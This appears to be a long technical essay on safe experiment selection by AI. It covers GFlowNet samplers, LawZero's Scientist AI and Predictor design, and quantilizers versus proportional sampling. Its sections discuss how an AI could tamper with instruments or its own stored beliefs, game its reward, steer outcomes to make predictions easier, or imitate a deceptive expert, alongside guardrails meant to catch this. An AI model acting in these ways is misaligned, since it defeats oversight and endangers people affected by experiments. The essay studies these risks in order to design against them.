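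Zykova-Myzina and colleagues point out that the best policy always builds the single highest-scoring object if the final score is the only reward and there is no entropy bonus. They think this explains why the first attempt to use PPO for this purpose, in the original GFlowNet paper, kept producing the same few molecules. The weight of the bonus also matters. Halving it, and scaling the backward rewards to match, is the same as raising β from 1 to 2, which gives the most informative of the four experiments 73% of the draws. Tiapkin and colleagues trained their molecule generators with exponents from 4 to 16, as is common in that field. A reviewer who wants to know how strongly a GFlowNet favors high scores therefore has to check these settings.

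In this kind of reinforcement learning, an action only adds a piece to a plan, and nothing happens in a lab until somebody runs the finished experiment. The network therefore can't tamper with an instrument during training. This protection weakens if the score comes from real measurements, or from people's ratings of the proposals, since the proposals could influence the raters.

### Where the approximation fails

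The proofs so far assume that the loss is exactly zero, which never happens with a real neural network. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that reducing the trajectory balance loss brings the sampler closer to its target. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the distance between the sampler and its target is at most a constant times the square root of the loss multiplied by a *coverage ratio*. This ratio is large, and the bound is therefore weak, when training rarely visits the routes where the sampler is wrong.

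Suppose the two sides of the balance condition typically differ by about 10%. With perfect coverage, trajectory balance bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over both directions, at about 0.2 nats. If training visits some of the wrong routes 100 times too rarely, the bound rises to 2, which guarantees very little. If it never visits them, there is no bound. Hu and colleagues also show that more training can't reduce the error below a minimum set by what the network can represent, and they say that researchers still need to check whether their conditions hold for neural networks.

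A low loss can hide a missing group of good experiments, because a network that trains on its own samples computes the loss only on those samples. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The sampler moves along a chain of 100 states, and at each one it either stops or moves on. Stopping at the first or last state scores 101, and stopping anywhere else scores 1. A correct sampler would stop at the first state about a third of the time. An untrained sampler that stops with probability one half at every state reaches the end about once in 10³⁰ tries. Training makes this worse at first, because the network soon learns that stopping immediately scores well. It took about 190,000 trajectories to find the last state.

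Malek and colleagues fixed this by training a second GFlowNet to find trajectories where the first has a high loss, then training the first on those trajectories. On a harder sequence task, this found over 40 times as many distinct good solutions. Missing a region usually means gaining less information, but it could also make a sampler look safer than it is. If the extreme experiments are in a region the network hasn't found, they won't appear in test draws, and further training may uncover them later.

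In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) proved that the harm from a wrong flow depends on where it occurs and can be greatest near the start. In the gene example, moving 25 percentage points from gene B to gene A at the first fork sends 25% of all draws to the wrong experiment. The same shift in the choice of dose after gene A misplaces only about 6%, because only a quarter of the draws reach that choice.

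Errors on ordinary experiments also matter, because there are so many of them. If the network underestimates each of the 989 ordinary experiments on the example menu by half, the total falls from 104.9 to about 55, and the chance of sampling the extreme experiment nearly doubles, to 1.8%, even though the network scored that experiment correctly.

**Some networks can't represent the target.** Many GFlowNets use graph neural networks, which process molecules and other structures as points joined by links. These networks can't distinguish some links that differ. Da Silva and colleagues give a case with two possible links, one leading to a score of 4 and the other to a score of 8. The network gives each a 50% chance instead of one third and two thirds, however long it trains. This case is solved if the network's input also includes the object that each link would produce. *Learning a Mixture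 of GFlowNets* (2026) instead attaches random numbers to the points so that the network can distinguish them. It proves that, for a certain way of building graphs, such a network can come arbitrarily close to any target with high probability.

Researchers often judge a GFlowNet by how many high-scoring objects it finds or by the average score of its samples, but these tests can fail to detect when it samples from the wrong distribution. Da Silva and colleagues trained two GFlowNet variants with a constraint removed, so that they provably sampled from the wrong distribution. One popular accuracy measure gave both variants 100% on every task, but gave a correctly trained GFlowNet 94% on one task and 81% on another.

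That measure divides the average score of the samples by the average score that correct sampling would give, and caps the result at 100%. A maximizer would also get 100%, so a team that relied on this test could unknowingly pick the sampler that most favors the top scores. Da Silva and colleagues propose taking small random groups of objects and checking whether the sampler's probabilities within each group match the scores. On two tasks where they could compute the true error, their test's results correlated closely with it (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90) and took up to a thousand times less computing.

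Even a perfect sampler reproduces the errors in its scores. True scores often take too much computation to use during training, so developers train a second model, a *proxy*, to predict them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *COFlowNet* that the proxy can be unreliable when data is scarce, and the GFlowNet trained on it then performs badly. They instead train without a proxy, using only experiments with known scores, and penalize flow through steps that never appear in the data. The penalty also makes sense for safety, but it steers the sampler away from unfamiliar experiments that would have been informative.

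A bad score affects a proportional sampler less than it affects a maximizer. On the earlier list of 990 ordinary and 10 strange experiments, the maximizer chose a strange one about nine times in ten. If negative estimates count as zero, the proportional sampler chooses one about 2% of the time, roughly twice their share of the list. This advantage depends on strange experiments being rare. When a GFlowNet can assemble 10¹⁶ candidates and the proxy has learned from a few thousand, nearly all the candidates are strange, and most of the experiments it samples will be ones whose scores are least reliable.

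When the score is information gain, every new result changes it, so the trained flows go out of date. Until the network is retrained, it samples experiments in proportion to their information gain before the last result. Bengio, Jain and colleagues planned for something similar in drug discovery, where they update the proxy whenever new lab results arrive.

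## What does the Scientist AI proposal say about choosing experiments?

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that a GFlowNet suggest experiments to scientists, who would run them and add the results to the data that a Scientist AI learns from. Accounts of the design from 2026 describe a system that only makes predictions and don't assign the choice of experiments to any part of it. The formal safety argument that came with this change doesn't cover a component that proposes experiments.

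### From molecules to experiments

The 2025 plan adapts an idea from drug and materials research. Jain and colleagues describe science as a loop in which researchers analyze data, form hypotheses, design experiments and run them, and they see uses for GFlowNets in the first three stages. One GFlowNet could sample causal models that fit the data, such as different maps of which genes switch on which others. An experiment can be informative where the sampled maps differ. Another GFlowNet could then sample experiments, with information gain or gain per unit of cost as its reward.

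The Scientist AI proposal uses drug candidates to argue for sampling. A computer can estimate how tightly each molecule binds to a target protein, but the tightest binder may be useless or harmful in the body because it also binds to many other proteins. Its close relatives would probably fail for the same reason. If each chemical family has an even chance of failing this way, independently of the others, a batch of 100 molecules from the top-scoring family has a 1 in 2 chance of being worthless, while a batch spread over ten families has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

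Spreading a batch over several families protects the budget when one success is enough, but it is a poor way to protect people when even one accident is unacceptable. If each family has an independent 1% chance of exploding during synthesis, a batch from one family has a 1% chance of an explosion. A batch spread over ten families has about a 9.6% chance, although fewer of its molecules explode when that happens.

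### The research cycle

In the 2025 proposal, the Scientist AI assigns probabilities to competing theories based on the data. A separate network, the *experiment generator*, proposes experiments that should help tell the theories apart. People carry out or simulate these experiments, and the results are added to the data for the next round.

Bengio and colleagues present this cycle as evidence that research doesn't need AI agents. They add that most investigations stay within one field, so a narrow system might be enough for now. If a project needs broader abilities, a general Scientist AI could generate training data for a narrow one that knows only the relevant field. A generator that knows only chemistry would struggle to propose an experiment that works by persuading people, though it could still propose something physically dangerous, such as heating a sealed tube to 350 °C.

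The same paper explains that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into its next query. The research cycle comes close to this, since each round of results shapes the next round of proposals. The main difference is that people decide whether to run each experiment. A lab that passed the proposals straight to robots would remove that difference without changing the AI.

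The proposal also uses GFlowNets to sample theories, where the case for exact proportionality is much stronger. A theory with a probability of 20% should make up 20% of the samples, because averaging the predictions of the sampled theories then gives the correct overall forecast. There is no similar reason for a lab to run experiments exactly in proportion to their information gain.

### How the generator gets its scores

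A GFlowNet needs a score for every experiment it builds during training, and simulating each one from scratch would be slow. Bengio and colleagues therefore add another network, the *information-gain estimator*, which reads a description of an experiment and predicts its expected information gain. Each training example for the estimator takes three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment.
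2. The Scientist AI samples a theory that is relevant to the experiment, favoring theories it considers probable.
3. The Scientist AI samples an outcome, on the assumption that the theory is true and that someone runs the experiment.

The training target is the same log ratio as in the opening section's simulation method, and the Scientist AI supplies both of its probabilities. A network trained to minimize squared error on these targets learns to predict their average, which is the expected information gain.

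Estimating the information gain of the dye test to within about 0.03 bit takes about 1,000 simulated runs, so training a GFlowNet on a million such experiments this way would take a billion runs. A trained estimator could need far less computation, because it scores each experiment in a single pass and can apply what it learned from one experiment to similar ones.

Because the candidates come from the generator, the estimator gets more training examples of the experiments that the generator currently proposes most often. If the estimator scores an experiment too high, the generator will propose it more often, and the extra training examples should bring the score down. An experiment scored too low will seldom be proposed, so the error may last. The correction of high scores partly counters the tendency to select overestimated experiments. It doesn't help when the Scientist AI's model is wrong,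 as with the drug trial at high doses, because every training example comes from the Scientist AI's own simulations.

The scores also depend on which theories count as "relevant" in the second step. Counting the grains of sand on a beach would settle many hypotheses about the beach, so a generator rewarded for learning about everything might propose it. Restricting the theories to those that matter for a project solves this, but Bengio and colleagues don't specify who decides which theories matter.

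### What "increases with" allows

According to Bengio and colleagues, the generator should sample experiments "with probability that increases with the information gain". This is a weaker condition than proportionality because it leaves the exponent β open and also allows rules that don't raise the score to a power.

For example, the generator could sample each experiment in proportion to 2 raised to the power of its score in bits. On the example menu, the extreme experiment would then have a 0.19% chance per draw, compared with 0.95% under the proportional sampler. If the generator first multiplied the score by ten, the chance would be 31%. Under both rules, probability increases with information gain.

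The multiplier works like an inverse *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a sampler favors high scores. In a passage about searching for explanations, Bengio and colleagues point out that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. They don't suggest doing this to the experiment generator, but a lab that wanted faster results could do it by changing one number. The generator would still fit the description in the proposal, which therefore doesn't commit anyone to mild optimization.

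### Cautions about plans and tampering

The 2025 paper warns that asking a Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even without a reward function. Sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization", and if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the system might find unsafe loopholes.

Suppose, for example, that 99% of a chemist's possible plans are routine and 1% are drastic. The chemist asks the system for plans that would settle a certain question. If a routine plan settles it 10% of the time and a drastic plan always does, Bayes' rule makes about 9% of the sampled plans drastic. If the chemist needs the answer within a week, and only one routine plan in 1,000 is fast enough while every drastic plan is, about 91% of the sampled plans are drastic. In both cases the system samples plans in proportion to their probability given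 the request, but making the request harder has much the same effect as using a stronger optimizer.

One of the paper's remedies is to phrase queries as hypotheticals, asking how likely an event would be if the AI's answer had no influence on the world, for example because someone deleted it immediately. The AI then has no reason to favor self-fulfilling answers. Another instance of the Scientist AI can separately judge whether showing people the answer would do harm.

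For experiments, Bengio and colleagues add the two safeguards against tampering mentioned earlier. They exclude tampering from the experiment's scope and treat the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world.

Treating the computations as external prevents an experiment from scoring well by editing the AI's stored beliefs. Suppose a proposed experiment edits the file that stores those beliefs so that one theory has a probability of 1. If the scorer counts that file as part of the world, the edit removes all uncertainty and the experiment gets the highest possible score. If the scorer computes the beliefs from the evidence, outside the hypothetical world, the edit has no effect and the experiment scores zero.

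A rule that excludes tampering also has to cover everything else, including instruments, samples and people. Paying survey respondents for their time is normal practice, but paying them for a particular answer ruins the survey. Cleaning a camera's lens and taping a photograph over it both change what the camera records, but only the second is tampering. Bengio and colleagues don't give a rule for separating such cases. Misjudging one matters mostly when the model of the experiment is wrong or the quantity being studied can change, because only then can interference raise the score.

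Hypotheticals may also become harder to use as the cycle continues. According to the paper, if a hypothetical contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could count as correct. After 500 rounds, much of the data would come from experiments the AI had proposed. A hypothetical in which the AI had never influenced anything would then fit the data badly, so users would have to suppose only that its next answer has no influence.

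The remaining protection is the guardrail, which estimates the probability that a proposal violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule and blocks the proposal if that probability is above a threshold. Suppose the rule is not to harm volunteers, the threshold is 1%, and a trial has a 0.2% chance of injuring someone and a 3% chance of causing lasting distress. The trial would pass if "harm" meant only injury, but the guardrail blocks it because distress is also a plausible kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when the estimates themselves are uncertain.

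### A system with no drive to experiment

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is building Scientist AI, in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In March 2026 LawZero published *The Scientist AI*, a nontechnical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026). The overview takes a different position on experiments. It notes that scientifically useful experiments can be harmful, but that the Scientist AI doesn't run any and doesn't seek understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data.

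If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages their predictions instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them. In the overview's words, it has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world". Suppose the puncture explanation of the antibiotic gives a 90% chance that the drug kills a resistant strain, and the protein explanation gives a 20% chance. If the two explanations are equally likely, the system answers 55%. More computing won't improve this forecast, because it already reflects the available evidence. Somebody has to obtain new evidence, for instance by running the dye test.

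This is closer to the theorist in Bengio's earlier essay than to the research cycle of 2025. The overview defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and an experiment generator would fit that definition in a limited sense. It would not prefer any particular explanation to be true, but it would prefer situations in which scientists find out which one is.

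The overview divides the system into an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses, explanations and questions. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral, because the generator can do nothing without the estimator's approval. The generator may even produce misleading arguments, as long as the estimator can evaluate them neutrally. This division suits hypotheses better than experiments. A bad hypothesis does little harm once the estimator has given it a low probability, but the estimator may not detect a bad experiment until someone has run it.

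### A safety bound for the Predictor only

In July 2026, LawZero released a formal treatment by Bengio and colleagues of the *Predictor*, the component that takes a statement with some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers train it to match the answers Bayes' rule would give from a fixed dataset, and "not to resolve uncertainty any further than that".

Training must satisfy *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in the training objective, the weight updates or the choice of which saved version to keep may reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

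The paper also gives a mathematical version. If the possible futures are relabeled in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as by swapping heads and tails on a future coin toss, training must treat a predictor and its relabeled version the same way. A training signal that favored predictors whose answers tend to bring about heads would break this rule.

A preference for certainty is a harder case because it treats heads and tails alike. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right at random, and each forecast shifts the odds of the next move. The symmetry rules out a predictor that steers the marker to a chosen spot on the right, but Bengio and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out steering toward the center. By the same reasoning, the symmetry doesn't seem to rule out pushing the marker further in the direction it has already gone, which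 would make the moves easier to predict. The plain-language requirement still forbids training for this because it bans every reward for consequences.

The main theorem puts an upper bound of C × R on the probability of training a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind a guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with a similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The paper argues, but doesn't prove, that both numbers should be small for realistic threats.

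R should be small because the harms in question require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error were independent and had a 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. C should be small because the training signal never points toward harm.

Neither reason applies well to an experiment generator. One bad proposal can be enough to hurt someone, and the proportional sampler draws the extreme experiment on the example menu about once in 105 tries. Training also rewards the generator for information, which extreme experiments often provide. On a plain reading, the rule for the Predictor would even forbid this reward, since learning something is a predicted consequence of running the proposed experiment. The rule covers only the Predictor, so a lab could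 still train a generator as a separate network, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

The Predictor could act as a guardrail for such a generator. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. Raising the chance of an injury from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 counts the same as raising it from 1% to 50%, because both add about 4.6 to the log-odds. This comparison suits extreme experiments, which can multiply a low risk many times while leaving it small in absolute terms. But blocking such an experiment would then depend on a single judgment about an unusual procedure, probably based on little data. Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from a lack of data.

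A generator could also affect the Predictor through the data. The theorem is meant for a dataset that nobody has selected to steer the Predictor, and a generator that chooses experiments chooses much of the data that later versions learn from. Yet the separate argument that the Predictor is accurate requires the data to become more and more informative about how the world works. The Predictor does nothing to obtain such data, so people or some other component must obtain it.

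### Where the choice of experiments could go

The 2026 design puts any agency in the *Scaffold*, the code that calls the Predictor and other tools and decides what to release. The Scaffold may even use the Predictor to check suggestions from an untrusted AI agent, so the whole system can be an agent although the Predictor isn't. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to make every selection by explicit criteria that people have audited. Their examples of such criteria include calibration and predicted harm, but not information gain. They leave richer forms of agency to future work.

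The Scaffold is a natural place to choose experiments because choosing from a short list takes only a few lines of code. For the dye test, a program would ask the Predictor how likely the puncture explanation is, how likely a glow is if that explanation is true, and how likely a glow is if it is false. From the answers of 50%, 90% and 10%, it would calculate an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. It could score every test on the list this way and use the scores to draw one at random. Removing the drive to experiment from the Predictor therefore doesn't stop anyone from adding one in the code around it, though a reviewer could at least read the value of β in that code.

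If the code had to search 10¹⁶ candidates, it would need a trained GFlowNet, which would make it less transparent. A reviewer could still read the formula for the reward, but would have to test the network to find out which experiments it favors.

LawZero has said little about which of these it intends. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its press release for the formal paper, and *The Case for Scientist AI*, a blog post, don't mention choosing experiments. The press release assigns actions such as searching and using tools to separate, auditable code with a guardrail. In it, LawZero expects the Scientist AI to help researchers by generating hypotheses and reasoning about probabilities, and describes agentic extensions as current research. The blog post compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can query, and also places explicit agency in the scaffolding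 code.

Another LawZero post, *Goals Without Authors*, describes explicit agency as a system that someone has wrapped in a loop. The research cycle in the 2025 proposal fits that description, so the experiment generator may have moved to the Scaffold. LawZero may instead have dropped it, but the move seems more likely because the formal paper refers to the 2025 proposal when it leaves out the safety of agentic scaffolds. Until work on that safety question appears, a lab that wants to put proportional sampling on top of a Predictor has to choose the exponent, define tampering and make the safety case itself.

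## Does proportional sampling inherit the safety guarantee of a quantilizer?

Proportional sampling inherits the guarantee only partly. A quantilizer draws at random from the top-ranked fraction of a distribution that people already trust, and there is a short proof that this limits how much more harm it can do than that distribution. A proportional sampler has a similar limit, but its size depends on the scores. For a plain GFlowNet, the limit is also relative to a distribution that nobody has judged to be safe.

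### Good enough instead of best

Quantilizers are an example of *mild optimization*, which means designs that pursue a goal well enough without pushing it as far as possible. For example, a lab that needs about half a bit of information from its next experiment gains little by searching a million more candidates for one that yields 0.51 bit, and the longer search is more likely to turn up something strange.

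In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described how creatures *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested building AI systems that do the same. But satisficing sets a minimum and no maximum. On the example menu, a satisficer that requires at least 0.5 bit will accept any of 11 experiments, and if it considers the extreme one first, it will run that one every time. It might also accept the plan "build a maximizer and do whatever it recommends", since that plan meets the minimum too.

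Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, made the idea more precise in a 2016 workshop paper that introduced the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing and says that a quantilizer can avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer, provided that doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution.

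### The quantilizer's two theorems

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability without using its score. In MIRI's example, γ weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of γ's probability, and samples from that part in proportion to γ. When q is 1, it samples from γ itself. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only actions with nonzero probability under γ.

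If the base is uniform over the example menu and q is 0.1, the top tenth holds the extreme experiment, all 10 good ones, and 89 places that the ordinary experiments share equally. The quantilizer then picks the extreme experiment 1% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and an ordinary one 89% of the time.

Taylor's guarantee is about hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Write c(x) for the cost of action x, which can be any number that isn't negative. Then

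expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base

A quantilizer that keeps a fraction q of the base distribution makes each surviving action 1/q times as likely and never takes the others, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base. This bound holds even if we don't know how harmful each action is. For example, if the base injures someone once in a million draws, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000.

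A second theorem states that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. If a rule makes one experiment 20 times as likely as the base does, and all the harm is in that experiment, the rule's expected harm is 20 times the base's. So a rule whose expected harm is at most ten times the base's for *every* possible cost can't make any experiment more than ten times as likely. Under that cap, the way to get the highest expected score is to raise the best experiment to the cap, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. On the example menu, this gives 1% to the extreme experiment, 1% to each good one and the rest to the ordinary ones, which is the same as the 0.1-quantilizer.

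*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses these theorems to derive a guarantee about overall performance. If the scores of actions drawn from the base distribution exceed their true performance by k on average, and no action performs better than its score, then a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q.

This formula helps a lab choose q. Suppose the lab measures harm by how many bits of information it would give up to avoid that harm, and the base has an average hidden harm of 0.002 bit. Copying the base guarantees 0.103 bit per experiment on the example menu. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.129 bit, and the best choice, q = 0.011, guarantees 0.36 bit. At q = 0.001 the quantilizer always runs the extreme experiment, and the guarantee falls to −1 bit because all the hidden harm might be in that experiment.

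### A bound for proportional samplers

The same one-step proof works for a proportional sampler. The following bound is an original derivation rather than a published theorem.

Give the sampler a base γ, so that it draws each experiment with probability proportional to γ(x) × s(x). To make the probabilities sum to one, divide by the base's mean score, which is the average of s(x) when the base does the choosing:

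p(x) = γ(x) × s(x) / (mean score)

The *selection ratio* of an experiment, meaning how many times likelier the rule makes it than the base does, is therefore s(x) divided by the mean score. No ratio is larger than that of the top-scoring experiment. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives

expected cost under the sampler ≤ (top score / mean score) × expected cost under the base

On the example menu with a uniform base, the mean score is 0.1049 bit and the top score is 1 bit, so the factor is 9.5. A 0.1-quantilizer has a similar factor, 10, and gains slightly more information.

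The sampler's expected harm is often lower than the bound. It equals the base's expected harm multiplied by the harm-weighted average score and divided by the mean score. If only the extreme experiment is harmful, the sampler's expected harm is 9.5 times the base's. If every experiment is equally harmful, the two are equal, and if only the ordinary ones are harmful, the sampler's is about 5% lower. The bound is therefore tight when high scores and harm go together, as in the drug trial, where larger doses are more informative and more dangerous.

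Information gain usually has an upper limit, whereas an ordinary reward can be as large as its designer likes. An experiment can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so its expected gain is at most the entropy of the hypotheses. The gain also can't exceed the entropy of the result, so a yes-or-no test gives at most 1 bit however many hypotheses there are. If the limit is 1 bit and the mean score under the base distribution is 0.1 bit, proportional sampling makes any experiment at most 10 times as likely as it was under that distribution.

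The ceiling on the score doesn't help much when good experiments are rare. If the mean score is 0.001 bit, the selection ratio can be 1,000. The drug trial has no ceiling, because the unknown effect and the reading can both take any value. If most trials in the base distribution use a dose of 1, worth 0.5 bit, a trial at dose 100 has a selection ratio of about 13, and one at dose 1 million has a ratio of about 40. A designer can restore the ceiling by capping every score at, say, 2 bits, which would limit the ratio to about 4.

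The factor grows quickly with the exponent β. When scores are raised to the power β before sampling, the selection ratio is s(x)^β divided by its average under the base distribution. On the example menu, the largest ratio is 9.5 at β = 1 and about 75 at β = 2.

The bound holds even if the scores are wrong, because it is calculated from the same estimated scores that the sampler uses. Overestimating an experiment's score makes the experiment likelier to be chosen, but its selection ratio is still at most the highest estimated score divided by the mean estimated score.

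### What a GFlowNet uses as its base

A plain GFlowNet has an implicit base distribution that is uniform over everything it can build, because it would sample uniformly if every score were the same. The bound therefore limits the sampler's expected harm to at most 9.5 times, or 1,000 times, that of an experiment put together at random. For a GFlowNet that combines 16 settings with ten choices each, the base includes every combination of reagents, temperatures and pressures that the settings allow, and nobody has checked these combinations for safety.

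One argument that random behavior is safe comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper shows that under certain conditions a very capable system that optimizes an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, while a random policy doesn't. It attributes the catastrophe to the system's competence. For example, a humanoid robot falls over and lies there when an untrained network chooses its movements, but a superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world.

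This argument is persuasive for manipulative experiments, because text sampled from a uniform base has almost no chance of manipulating anyone. It is less persuasive for chemistry, where some dangerous experiments, such as heating a volatile solvent in a sealed glass tube, take no skill.

Even where a random base is harmless, the bound may be useless, because candidates that yield no information lower the base's expected harm and raise the selection ratio by the same factor. Adding 999,000 harmless experiments worth 0 bits to the example menu lowers the base's chance of picking the extreme experiment from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but raises the largest selection ratio from 9.5 to about 9,500. The sampler still picks the extreme experiment 0.95% of the time. A reviewer who looked at only the selection ratio or only the base would wrongly conclude that the sampler's risk had changed.

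A trusted base has to come from human decisions, such as a set of experiments that scientists have proposed and a safety committee has approved. A developer could train a generative model on records of those experiments and then train the GFlowNet on γ(x) × s(x) instead of s(x). This works if the model can compute γ(x), the probability of an experiment, as a language model can by multiplying the probabilities of the words it writes. Z, the GFlowNet's estimate of the total score, then estimates the base's mean score, so the developer can estimate the bound by dividing the top score by Z.

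Suppose the trusted base picks the extreme experiment on the example menu once in 100,000 draws and treats the others equally. The proportional sampler then picks it about once in 10,400 draws, compared with once in 105 when the base is uniform. The selection ratio is nearly the same for both bases, so nearly all of the improvement comes from changing the base.

An experiment unlike any approved protocol has a tiny base probability. A sampler limited to 10 times that probability will almost never propose it, even if it is harmless and would settle the question.

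### Six rules compared

The table compares how far several rules for choosing an experiment can move from a base. The *divergence* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base, which is the average log selection ratio over the rule's own draws. The numbers are for the example menu with a uniform base, and rules split ties evenly.

| Rule | Largest selection ratio | On the menu | Divergence from the base | On the menu |
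|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 / γ(top candidate) | 1,000 | log₂ of that ratio | 10 bits |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1/q | 10 | at most log₂(1/q) | 0.23 bit |
| Proportional sampler | top score / mean score | 9.5 | average of log₂(score / mean score) | 0.07 bit |
| Softmax, multiplier 10 | 2^(10 × top score) / mean of 2^(10 × score) | 308 | average log₂ of the selection ratio | 2.4 bits |
| Best-of-n, n = 10 | at most n | just under 10 | at most log₂ n − 1.44 (n − 1)/n | 0.21 bit |
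| Satisficer, at least 0.5 bit | up to 1 / γ(any candidate that passes) | up to 1,000 | up to log₂ of that ratio | up to 10 bits |

A softmax weights each candidate by 2 raised to a multiple of its score. Best-of-n draws n candidates from the base and keeps the one with the highest score. An experiment can win only if it is among the n draws, so best-of-n can't make it more than n times as likely as the base does. A guarantee like the quantilizer's follows, with 1/q replaced by n. Researchers often quoted the divergence formula in the table as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. On the menu, the formula gives 2.0 bits, about ten times the true divergence, because so many experiments are tied.

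The rules are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Marklund and colleagues study the distribution that maximizes λ × (expected score) minus the divergence from a base, where λ measures optimization pressure. The solution is a softmax, which multiplies each base probability by e raised to λ times the score. If the score is the logarithm of the information gain, this is the problem that a GFlowNet solves, with a base added and λ in the role of β. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* similarly shows that best-of-n is essentially what reinforcement learning from human feedback would learn after a suitable transformation of the reward, and that no rule beats the base model more often for the same divergence. The results of all these rules depend on the quality of the score, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld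 and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the effectiveness of best-of-n depends critically on the model that does the scoring.

The divergence in the table is never larger than the logarithm of the largest selection ratio, so a small ratio guarantees a small divergence, but a small divergence can occur with a very large ratio. Suppose a rule follows the base 99.9% of the time and otherwise runs one particular experiment, which the base would run once in a billion draws. Its divergence is only about 0.02 bit, less than the proportional sampler's, but it makes that experiment a million times as likely. If that experiment is the catastrophic one, the small divergence gives no protection.

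This matters because developers usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence when they train language models to stay close to a base model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead, which averages the square of the selection ratio under the base and subtracts 1. The chi-squared divergence is about 1,000 for the rule in the last paragraph, so penalizing it picks up what the Kullback–Leibler penalty misses. For a proportional sampler, it equals the variance of the scores divided by the square of their mean, which is 0.22 on the example menu.

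The reason for having a base policy also applies to information gain. A designer picks a proxy because it tracks the true goal under familiar behavior. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but not when a system optimizes it. Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a base policy. They prove that maximizing the proxy with a large enough penalty on chi-squared divergence from the base policy improves the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Their penalty compares the situations that the new and base policies lead to, as well as the actions they take. It prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in language model training and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control.

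### Safer only where it is weaker?

The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing gains little over the base distribution. To do something that the base rarely does, a quantilizer needs a small q, which weakens the guarantee by a factor of 1/q. If the base is a language model that imitates good human experts, a smaller q leads to stranger imitations, perhaps including a deceptive AI that poses as an expert. A q-quantilizer also needs about 1/q samples for each answer, so a small q takes a lot of compute.

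Suppose a proposal from the base distribution solves a problem 1% of the time and injures someone once in 10 million runs. A 0.01-quantilizer that ranks proposals perfectly solves the problem on every run, with a risk of injury of at most 1 in 100,000. A lab that instead ran proposals from the base distribution until one worked would need about 100 runs on average, with the same total risk. In the worst case, the quantilizer avoids about 99 failed experiments but is no safer than repeated sampling.

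That worst case requires all the harm to lie in the proposals that work. If harm is unrelated to success, the quantilizer's risk stays at 1 in 10 million per run, and the lab solves the problem with a hundredth of the risk. A comment under the post also replies that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that doesn't start from human behavior at all. The example menu supports this comparison, since the maximizer runs the extreme experiment every time.

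If the base distribution solves a problem only once in a trillion tries, a selection ratio large enough to solve it reliably makes the guarantee worthless. Taylor's paper therefore offers quantilizers for "limited optimization". Choosing experiments is often a limited problem of this kind, since useful experiments may be as common as 1 in 100. Taylor also proposed a version called targeted impact, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain and aims to gain the benefits of stronger optimization without a proportional rise in harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* couldn't find where this improvement comes from.

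Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Some objective and some amount of optimization pressure will beat the uninformed base, however little information the objective carries about what people want. This holds as long as the equally good policies in that base would turn out to differ in value. The theorem gives no method for finding a useful amount of pressure. They also point out that limiting a system's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

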